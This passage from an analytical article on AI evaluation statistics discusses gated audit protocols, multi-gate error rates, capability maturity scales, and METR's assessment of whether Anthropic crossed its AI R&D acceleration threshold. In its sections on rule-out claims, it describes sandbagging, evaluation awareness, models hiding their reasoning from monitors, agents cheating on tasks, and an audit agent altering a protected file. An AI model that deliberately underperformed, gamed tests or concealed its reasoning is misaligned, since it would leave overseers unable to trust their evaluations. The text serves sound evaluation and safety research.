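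**Gate 2** tests whether the research was necessary. Fresh agents get the same model, tools, budget and starting information as the original agent, plus any web pages it read, but they don't get the run's history and can't make new measurements. If any fresh agent produces, by any method, a valid output that scores within a small tolerance of the original, it has "recovered" the result and the Core claim is refuted. If none does, the upper confidence bound on the recovery rate must also be at most 5%. By the formula for zero observed events, this takes 90 attempts at an error rate of 1%. Ning and colleagues registered 96.

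Gate 2 can catch improvements that are real but that the model could reach without doing the experiments. In one development case, an agent improved a solution to a packing problem from 0.914 to 0.935, about twice the smallest useful gain. A fresh agent without the history then found two solutions that scored slightly higher.

The ban on recoveries is stricter than the 5% limit. A result that 1% of fresh agents could recover is well within the limit, but the ban would reject it 62% of the time after 96 attempts and 98% of the time after 384. A more thorough audit is therefore more likely to reject the same result. The ban makes sense if the claim is that no other route exists, but it produces many false fails if the claim is only that other routes are rare.

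**Gate 3** tests whether feedback from the experiments helped. Pairs of fresh agents start from the same saved point in the research, and one receives true measurements while the other receives uninformative messages. In the real-data audits, the lower bound on the difference in success rates had to be at least 0.30, the sum of a smallest useful effect of 0.20 and a safety margin of 0.10. A separate check compares two kinds of uninformative message on problems the agents can already solve. If the wording alone changed the results, the main comparison would be hard to trust.

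### What the audits found

The two main real-data audits used a dataset on yacht hulls and one on radar signals from the ionosphere. In each, the agent studied a data-analysis program with four on/off settings, or 16 configurations. It started with the measured performance of two configurations, chose eight more to measure and predicted the other six. Its score measures how accurately the completed table of 16 results shows the effect of switching each setting, and a perfect table scores 1.

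| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0 | 0.099 |
| Agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that counts as a recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best of 96 fresh agents without measurements | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Upper bound on the recovery rate (limit 0.05) | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |
| Fresh runs that reached the target with true feedback | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Fresh runs that reached it with uninformative feedback | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
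| 99% interval for the effect of feedback | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.78 |
| Core | Pass | Pass |
| Evidence | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The Core passes are weaker evidence than they look. The original agent's table contained ten measured values, because the evaluator inserted the eight new measurements automatically, while the fresh agents' tables contained only two. Inserting those eight values and filling the other six places with an average would have scored 0.299 on Yacht and 0.426 on Ionosphere, which is enough to clear Gate 1, where the smallest useful gain was 0.20. The agent's predictions added a further 0.469 and 0.229. Gate 2 therefore shows that the result depended on having measurements, as expected. Comparing the agent with others that received eight randomly chosen measurements would have been more informative.

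Only some of the fresh runs with true feedback reached the target because the target was the score of a single run. Each new run chose its own eight configurations and made its own predictions, so the scores varied. When two runs follow the same procedure, each is equally likely to do better, so on average about half of new runs should reach an earlier run's score, or slightly more with the tolerance. The 16 of 30 on Ionosphere fits that expectation. The 9 of 30 on Yacht suggests that the original run was somewhat better than usual, which is unremarkable for a single run.

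This variation made the third gate very hard to pass. By the protocol's method, true feedback would have had to win at least 23 of the 30 pairs, with no wins for uninformative feedback. An agent that reaches the target 53% of the time, as on Ionosphere, has less than a 1% chance of doing that. The same proportions would have needed about 80 pairs to pass. More pairs might have been affordable, since the whole Ionosphere audit cost only $33 in model use.

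The Yacht result is also stronger evidence than its interval suggests. The two agents differed in nine pairs, and the one with true feedback did better in all nine. If feedback made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. Feedback therefore very likely helped, but the data don't show an improvement of the required 0.30.

The check on uninformative messages was also inconclusive. On Yacht, one agent altered a protected file, which left 59 usable pairs out of 60 and an incomplete audit. On Ionosphere, one of the 60 pairs had different outcomes under the two kinds of message, which pushed the interval outside the permitted range of ±0.10. Even 60 pairs with matching outcomes give an interval of ±0.095, so the check could pass only if every pair matched.

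Two artificial tasks cleared all three gates. In both, true feedback won all 30 pairs. One task passed only after Ning and colleagues corrected a mistake in the program that applied their rules to the records.

None of the audits led to a formal certificate. Ning and colleagues designed the tasks, ran the agents and checked the records themselves. A certificate would require an independent authority to approve the question beforehand, hold the sealed test and countersign the outcome.

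### When an earlier gate is unresolved

A third dataset, on dry beans, shows what happens to a later gate when an earlier one has no verdict. One of the 96 fresh agents in Gate 2 created an extra file in a protected folder. Under the registered rules this made the audit incomplete, so Core was Inconclusive. Gate 3's results were strong, with 27 wins for true feedback, none for uninformative feedback and a lower bound of 0.48, but the Evidence grade was still "Not evaluated".

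That seems right. The 27 wins are good evidence that feedback helps on this task, regardless of the Gate 2 result. But the Evidence grade also covers the claim that agents without the research would rarely find the result, which Gate 3 doesn't test. Ning and colleagues later decided that the extra file was harmless, which turned both grades into passes. They call the new verdicts exploratory because they changed the rule after seeing the Gate 2 scores.

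### False passes and false fails across several gates

Suppose a rule has three gates, each with a false-pass rate of 5%, and a system has to clear them all. If the system fails one of the requirements, it can pass overall only by wrongly clearing that gate. Its chance of passing is therefore

P(clears every gate) ≤ P(clears the gate it should fail) ≤ 5%.

This holds for any number of gates, whether or not their results are independent. If the system falls short of two requirements and the results are independent, its chance of passing falls to 0.25%.

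Drug regulators face the same problem when a treatment has to show a benefit on several outcomes at once. Statisticians call this an all-or-none rule or an intersection-union test. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* explains that each outcome can be tested at the full significance level without adjustment. A rule that requires success on only one of three outcomes does need an adjustment, as does testing many versions.

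The price of the all-or-none rule is more false fails. If each of three independent gates passes a deserving system 90% of the time, the system clears all three with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

| Number of gates | Chance that a deserving system passes, at 90% power per gate | Power each gate needs for 90% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 73% | 96.5% |
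| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |

The loss is smaller if a system that does well at one gate also tends to do well at the others. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives a medical example in which two independent outcomes, each with 80% power, have a combined power of 64%. More data can restore the power. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, a trial needs 64 participants per group for one outcome and 83 when two must both succeed.

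By this reasoning, Ning and colleagues did not need to divide their 5% among the gates to limit false passes overall. With the full 5%, Gate 2 would have taken 59 attempts instead of 90. But dividing the 5% lets a reader rely on all the bounds at once with 95% confidence, which justifies the extra attempts if people will quote the bounds separately.

Fixing the order of the gates also limits the risk of false claims. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the fixed-sequence method, in which researchers test claims in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5% significance level, and stop at the first one that does not pass. They may keep the claims that passed but can't make any later ones, however good the data look. The chance of making any false claim stays at 5%, because researchers can make one only if the first false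 claim in the sequence passes its test.

These calculations require each gate to have a known error rate, and many checklists have no known error rate. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) sets out four criteria for whether an AI system redesigns itself and labels systems "Full" or "Partial" on each. One criterion is that feedback from tests influences which new versions survive. The paper's small protocol keeps a new version if it solves more of ten programming tasks than the current one. If both versions solve each task half the time, the new one has a 41% chance of solving more tasks by luck. Selecting versions this way would meet the criterion even if the system never improved. Li and colleagues have not yet reported a run of the protocol.

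### The verdict on the hypothetical rule

The agent in the running example has a lower confidence bound of about 1.3 points on its gain and an upper bound of 1.8% on its cheating rate, so it fails both gates.

However, these results don't refute the claim, because that depends on the bound at the *other* end.

| Condition | Range between the two 95% bounds | Established if | Refuted if | Verdict |
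|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Useful gain | 1.3 to 8.7 points | Lower bound is at least 2 | Upper bound is below 2 | Not established |
| (b) Rare cheating | 0.3% to 1.8% | Upper bound is below 1% | Lower bound is above 1% | Not established |

The true gain could easily be 5 points and the true cheating rate 0.5%, in which case the agent meets both requirements. The gain could also be 1.5 points and the cheating rate 1.5%, in which case the agent meets neither.

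A wide range of results neither establishes nor refutes a claim. In 500 runs, one cheat or none would establish condition (b), ten or more would refute it, and two to nine would do neither. In the comparison on 400 tasks, the two systems' results differed on 80. With that many differences, the new system would have to solve at least 24 more tasks than the old one to pass, and the claim would count as refuted only if the new system solved at least 8 fewer. It solved 20 more, so the claim is neither established nor refuted.

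If two of the experts accept the work, the agent has met only one of the three conditions, so the overall verdict remains "not established". If two reject it, the agent fails the rule outright, because condition (c) depends on the vote itself, which can't be inconclusive. It would be sensible to collect more tasks and runs before asking the experts.

This rule would also reject most agents that deserve to pass. With tests of this size, an agent with a true gain of 5 points, a cheating rate of 0.1% and work that experts ought to accept would clear the first gate 38% of the time, the second 91% and the third 90%, assuming the independent panel described earlier. If the gates are independent, it would pass all three only 31% of the time. Most of the loss comes from the first gate, so extra money should go on held-out tasks. False passes are most likely at the panel, which accepts about 10% of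 bad work. An agent whose only fault is bad work therefore has about a 10% chance of passing overall, even if the other gates have error rates of 5%.

### Averages and gates

The alternative is to combine everything into one score. Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 for usefulness, 90 from reviewers and 30 for honesty. Its average is 70, so it passes a rule that requires an average of 65 but fails one that requires at least 60 on each part. *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* warns that a combined outcome in medicine can similarly mask different effects on its components.

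Averaging does reduce random error. If three independent measurements each have a standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 1.7. Averaging therefore works well for several measurements of the same ability, such as scores on different sets of programming tasks. It works badly when a high score on one requirement can't make up for a low score on another, as with usefulness and honesty.

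*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a maturity model that combines a weighted score with gates, and its results show how much the gates matter. The maturity model rates a released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 stripes, according to how well its developers have built in safeguards. Three copies of a language model give scores from 0 to 3 for 40 features, such as whether the agent can run forever and whether risky actions wait for a person's approval. Strong evidence and serious features count for more. The agent earns one stripe for every 12.5 points out of 100.

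The gates then cap the number of stripes an agent can get. An agent that lacks a basic feature, such as instructions for running it, gets none. An agent with a safety feature rated below 2 gets at most one, and no agent can get more than two until someone has demonstrated its safety features in runs. Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agents from their code and documentation alone, so none could get more than two stripes.

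| Stripes | Agents by score alone | Agents after applying the gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Part of this drop is due to missing information. When the judges had not seen the files needed for a gate, Naik and colleagues calculated the level twice, once counting the feature as failed and once ignoring it, and reported the range. The table shows the lower end. All nine agents at zero stripes have a range of 0 to 1, and three of those at one stripe have a range of 1 to 2. A range is more informative than the Discovery Certification Protocol's "Not evaluated", but a reader who sees only the lower number may mistake a gap in the assessment for a fault in the agent.

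### How much the cut-offs decide

Naik and colleagues chose the model's weights and cut-offs by their own judgement, then tested how much each choice mattered. They randomly varied the weights, the credit for evidence and the width of a stripe 2,000 times. The number of stripes earned by score typically changed for 9 of the 30 agents, but the final level changed for at most one. Lowering the safety cut-off from 2 ("adequate" safeguards) to 1 ("basic") changed the final level of 13 agents and raised the number with two stripes from 1 to 14. The final levels therefore depend much more on the safety cut-off than on the weights.

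The rule for missing information mattered about as much. Under an earlier version, which ignored features that the judges couldn't rate, no agent had zero stripes, 26 had one and 4 had two. Naik and colleagues disclose that they adopted the present rule after seeing those results, and they treat the 30 agents as a sample for developing the model.

The levels also depend on which files the judges see. When a second panel rated the same files, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When both the panel and the selection of files changed, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same, which is no better than chance. So with the gates, the level depends little on the weights, but it can easily change when a single safety rating crosses the threshold or is left blank.

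*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scale, which runs from fixed automation at level 0 through "Baby AGI" at level 3 and "Full AGI" at level 4 to superintelligence at level 5. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 1 on ten qualities, including autonomy, planning, memory and the ability to revise itself. Each level requires minimum scores on most of these qualities, such as 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for coordination at level 3. A system must also show that it keeps improving and can add new tools by itself.

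Chojecki combines the ten scores into an index with a weighted geometric mean,

*C* = (∏ *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*w*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>)<sup>1/*W*</sup>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score on quality *i*, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight and *W* is the sum of the weights. This punishes weak spots more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give an index of 0.72, compared with an average of 0.82. Only a score of exactly zero acts like a gate, because it makes the whole index zero.

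Systems at levels 0 and 1 have a self-revision score of zero by definition, so their index should also be zero. But Chojecki's illustrative table gives one such system 0.13 and another 0.40. The error doesn't affect the levels, because these depend on the separate minimums and audits.

The minimums are defaults, and Chojecki gives no evidence for their values. All the results are invented for illustration, because the benchmark for measuring the ten qualities does not exist yet. The most advanced of the invented systems has nine scores (physical action is optional) and meets the level 3 minimum on only one of them, use of tools. If every minimum were 0.12 lower, it would meet all nine. So whether people called this system "Baby AGI" could depend on a difference that nobody has justified.

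The scores also depend on a second set of cut-offs. To turn a raw result into a score from 0 to 1, the evaluator picks a low reference point and a high one, such as the performance of an expert team. A raw result of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.6 if the reference points are 0.3 and 0.8, but 0.5 if the upper one is 0.9. A system could therefore lose its level if the evaluator chose a stronger expert team. The required rate of self-improvement has no default value, so the auditor must set it.

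Chojecki also proves that, under certain assumptions, a level 3 system will eventually reach level 5. One assumption is that every score below its minimum keeps rising at no less than some fixed rate as the system spends more resources. Any such score must eventually reach its minimum, so the theorem largely assumes its conclusion. It gives no reason to think that a real system that cleared the level 3 gates would clear the others.

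## Deciding when the evidence neither passes nor fails

The agent in the running example received the verdict "not established". A developer that wants to announce an achievement only has to wait for more data. A safety team also needs a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, because the model may stay in use, with or without extra safeguards, while the team collects more data.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

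A safety team usually starts by trying to rule the danger out by showing that a model is below a threshold. An upper confidence bound below that threshold is not enough to show this, because the bound allows only for chance variation in the tasks and runs, and a model can score low for other reasons.

The evaluator may have failed to bring out the model's best performance. Suppose the threshold is completing half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model completes 28% of them, with an upper bound of 35%. In the cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. An improvement of that size would raise the upper bound to 56%, so the evaluator can't rule out that an attacker with more money would cross the threshold. A rule-out claim therefore needs an allowance for better elicitation, and the evaluator should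 set that allowance before seeing the scores.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to rule out if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness that OpenAI has reported in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it, but the effect could be large if it does. If a model recognised 60% of its tasks as tests and deliberately failed them all, an overall score of 20% would mean that it solved half of the remaining tasks.

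Evaluation awareness also weakens upper bounds on the rate of bad behaviour. By the formula for zero events, 300 runs without cheating give an upper bound of 1.0%. If the model behaved well in 180 of those runs because it recognised them as tests, only the other 120 are informative and the bound rises to 2.5%, but in practice nobody knows which runs to leave out.

Evaluators can look for signs of sandbagging in what a model writes while it works. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

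This kind of check is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A clean review is therefore weaker evidence for a rule-out claim about a current model than it was for GPT-5.

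A high score can be just as uninformative when the test is too easy. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is 2 units better scores 88%, a difference of 76 right answers on a test of 200 questions. Models 4 and 6 units above the test's difficulty are also 2 units apart, but they score 98.2% and 99.8%. That is a difference of about three answers, which a few wrongly marked questions could hide. Such a test shows that both models have at least a certain ability, but not how much more they have.

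Anthropic faced this problem when assessing the risk from automated AI research. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated that risk "low" in August, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, in comments on an earlier system card quoted by wunan, had already objected that scores so close to the maximum provide very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

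Surveys did not supply the missing evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion of low risk. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought the report's argument neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. This didn't mean that the risk was high, because an argument for a rule-out claim can fail even when the claim is true.

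### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, so an evaluator can also look for the acceleration itself. METR did this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews.

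The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before, according to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Based on all the evidence, METR also thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but "would not be surprised" if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR attached no probability to those two numbers, although news reports have presented them as a range that contains the true factor, and thezvi calls that range a "CI", or confidence interval. Only the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 has a stated error rate, and it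 covers only the benchmark trend.

The estimate depends on which models it includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7, and that METR got a higher one by adding newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. thezvi notes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. An outsider who applied Anthropic's threshold to released models would therefore be using old evidence and might reach a different verdict.

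The threshold also requires automated research to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

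Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

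The second point can be roughly quantified. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up the staff's work fourfold would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. If the relationship follows a power law, a twelvefold speedup of their work would make progress about 2.7 times as fast, and the measured 1.9-fold increase in progress would require a speedup of about five times. On these assumptions, either the employees overestimate their gains or their faster work has not yet shown up in the scores, and we can't tell which from the polls.

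METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. It says the estimate could also be too high, because the index favours tasks with easily checked answers or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate were 10% higher than the measured one, the acceleration factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7.

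Readers can't examine most of the key evidence, because the redactions described earlier removed it from the public version of METR's report, which was about 100 pages long in full. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves very little public evidence for the 80% figure. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the redacted evidence were unsure how to combine it.

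Epoch AI separately tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration. It fitted several curves to each, including a straight line and one that rises ever more steeply, and compared how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures, including the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seems to have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This makes an acceleration at Anthropic less surprising, but it also shows that a new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. A steeper trend alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's threshold has been crossed.

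### One interval and three verdicts

Leaving aside the question of cause, the answer to whether the pace has doubled depends on how the rule handles uncertainty.

| Rule | Figure to compare with 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the best estimate | 1.9 | Not crossed |
| Count the threshold as crossed only if the data show that it is | Lower bound, 1.5 | Not crossed |
| Count the threshold as crossed unless the data rule it out | Upper bound, 2.8 | Treat as crossed |

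If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above two. A rule that requires proof that the threshold has been crossed would ignore that chance. That would be appropriate if Anthropic wanted to advertise a doubling, but for a danger threshold, where missing the capability is the worse mistake, it makes more sense to require proof that the threshold has not been crossed.

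Going by the best estimate treats 1.9 and 1.1 alike when the threshold is 2. Anthropic's August risk report had this problem. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

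METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. A reader told only that the factor is below two would probably not guess how close it is. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not, which is compatible with the review's view because something can be plausible and still less likely than not.

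Waiting for a clearer answer is not very practical. If the true factor is 1.9, the upper bound has to fall from 2.8 to below 2, so the distance between the estimate and the bound must shrink to less than a ninth. The uncertainty in a trend falls roughly with the 1.5th power of the length of the series if new models keep arriving at the same rate, so this would need more than four years of data, rather than one. This assumes that the old rate is known exactly and that the new one stays constant, which it won't if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development.

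### What Anthropic's wording requires

Anthropic's policy doesn't use any of these three rules. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The other is the doubling, and here different parts of the threshold have different standards of proof:

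- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's findings easily meet the condition about the cause, since "plausible" is a low standard and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. They also give some support to the condition about the future. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its understanding had changed several times during the study.

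It is harder to judge whether the pace of progress has doubled. The policy compares the pace with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress the company has seen without them. METR's factor of 1.9 instead compares the present pace with the past one. If 20% of the acceleration has other causes, progress without AI would now run at about 1.18 times the old rate, and the ratio to that baseline would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. At the upper end of METR's interval, the ratio is only about 2.1. AI was probably already helping somewhat before October 2025, which would make the true baseline lower and the ratio higher. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities as a whole.

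The word "expect" makes a big difference here because a yearly average lags behind the current pace when progress is accelerating. If the pace had risen steadily over the year from 1.5 to 2.3 times the old rate, the average would be 1.9, but Anthropic would be moving at 2.3 times the old rate by the end. Someone who thinks the acceleration will continue can therefore expect a doubling without having observed one.

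Ajeya Cotra's reading, that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already, is much easier to defend if the threshold is judged by the word "expect" than by "observe". Anthropic came to a similar view five days after METR published. It announced in a 10 November amendment to its stock-market prospectus, quoted by Zinner, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models. In the previous version, from 2 November, Anthropic had warned only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

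The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the determination, says that Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This doesn't contradict the filing, which assesses the company's rate of progress rather than a single model. But someone who read only the newest model's card could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

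Deciding on the basis of expectations has a safety advantage, because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that produced it is over. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

The drawback is that outsiders have much less to check. As Zinner points out, the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration. "Expect" could mean a probability of 51% or 90%. Anthropic also removed its forecasts for future models from METR's report. A better rule would state the probability and the period. For example, the threshold could count as crossed when the company sees at least a 25% chance of a doubling within the next year. Others could then compare a series of such forecasts with what happened.

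McCandlish had promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. Two days after the determination, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, and Anthropic was still assessing the data. The determination was therefore made public in a prospectus before Anthropic had published its reasoning. Companies risk lawsuits if they leave important risks out of a prospectus, which may be why the determination appeared there first.

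### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

Developers had already adopted safeguards because they had not ruled out that a model had a capability, even though they had not confirmed it either. OpenAI did so for biological and chemical risks with GPT-5, as described earlier. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections its policy required for models past a biological threshold, although it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed that threshold.

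Anthropic's trials of biological planning with experts, described earlier, show how hard it can be to rule out a twofold improvement, the company's warning line. The measured improvements were just below it, at 1.82-fold for Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for Claude Opus 4.5. (The second figure matches METR's 1.97 for the pace of research by coincidence.) One can calculate how large a trial would have to be for such results to exclude a twofold improvement.

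Suppose that individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of half the group's average. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is then about 0.71/√*n*. To put the one-sided 95% upper bound below two, this must be smaller than

ln(2/*R*) / 1.645,

where *R* is the measured improvement. A result of 1.82 needs about 150 people in each group, and a result of 1.97 needs about 5,900. Few trials with biology experts could reach even the smaller number. A rule that compares only the best estimate with two would pass both models as safe, while one that demands proof would treat both as over the line unless the trials were very large.

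In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High level for AI self-improvement, rather than only failing to rule that level out, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, does not meet it. The two models can differ because the level depends on how much a particular model helps researchers, whereas Anthropic's threshold depends on the pace of the whole company.

OpenAI's published staff survey can support either verdict on High, as explained earlier. It also concerned coding agents in general, so it can't explain why Astra meets the level and Sol doesn't. When the evidence is close to the line, it is sensible for OpenAI to choose more safeguards, but that makes "meets High" a weaker claim about Astra's ability than it sounds.

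### The price of false alarms

Precaution has costs, and whether they are worth paying depends on the safeguard. Let *p* be the probability that a model or company has crossed the threshold, *M* the harm that the safeguard would prevent if so, and *F* the cost of using it for nothing. The safeguard is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Given the roughly 40% chance of a doubling at Anthropic, a safeguard is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than 1.5 times the harm a false alarm would do. If it is 20 times as great, a probability of 5% is enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why one threshold shouldn't trigger every response. A developer can reasonably start keeping better records at a probability that would not justify stopping its research.

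Most of what Anthropic plans to do at its threshold is relatively undemanding. Zinner describes what the policy calls "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models' aims match what it intended. A false alarm would be a serious burden mainly if these measures slowed the research a great deal. Triggering OpenAI's Critical level by mistake would be far more burdensome because that level calls for a halt to development.

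Delays also have drawbacks, although these are hard to measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months.

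Tech Trenches doubts that the new delay is much of a sacrifice, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. The objection is fair about verification, but it would also apply to a much longer delay, so it doesn't show that this one is a small sacrifice or useless. Letting an outside evaluator see the training schedule would settle more than arguing about motives.

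A precautionary rule produces many false alarms if the tests are poor. If a model really improves experts' planning 1.5-fold, a trial with 10 people in each group and the same variation as before would rule out a twofold improvement only about 36% of the time. In the other 64%, the developer would have to apply unnecessary safeguards. With 38 people in each group, false alarms would fall to about 20%, so the developer has a reason to pay for a better trial. A rule that requires proof of danger would create the opposite incentive, because a small trial almost never proves danger.

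No affordable trial can show that a model just below the threshold is under it, and adding participants doesn't help if the model is sandbagging. If a developer treats every new model as over the threshold, the result no longer distinguishes between models. The developer then needs a higher threshold, with a separate test, to decide when to add further safeguards.

Precautionary safeguards should also come with a stated condition for lifting them. The developer could specify in advance that it will lift them if, for example, a new trial with at least 150 people in each group puts the upper bound below two. Without such a condition, a developer under commercial pressure could declare the precaution unnecessary after a few months without incidents. That would be poor evidence, because the safeguards may be what prevented them.

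## Why a completed checklist can still mislead

Suppose the agent in the running example is retested on more tasks with more runs, and this time meets all three conditions of the hypothetical rule. The claim that it improves the training of other models could still be false, because a confidence bound is calculated with the tasks, scoring and limits taken as given and doesn't account for mistakes in any of them.

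### Whether the tasks represent the capability

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability or trait that people use them to judge. A perfect-looking score can lack this validity. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They swapped the demographic group in each question to see whether the model did better or worse, and its score didn't change at all. This could mean that the model is completely fair or that it can't answer the questions, since it got only 34% of the originals right, about what guessing would achieve with three options. A model that always picked the first option would also treat every group alike. Using more questions would measure the lack of change more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

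The usual remedy is to compare the score with other evidence. The score should agree with other tests of the same trait, differ from tests of unrelated traits and predict what happens outside the test. For an agent that improves training, the most convincing evidence would be a gain on a real project that nobody had set up as a test. Such studies are slow. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial on biological risk and found the results still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies are finished.

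### What a finite test can justify

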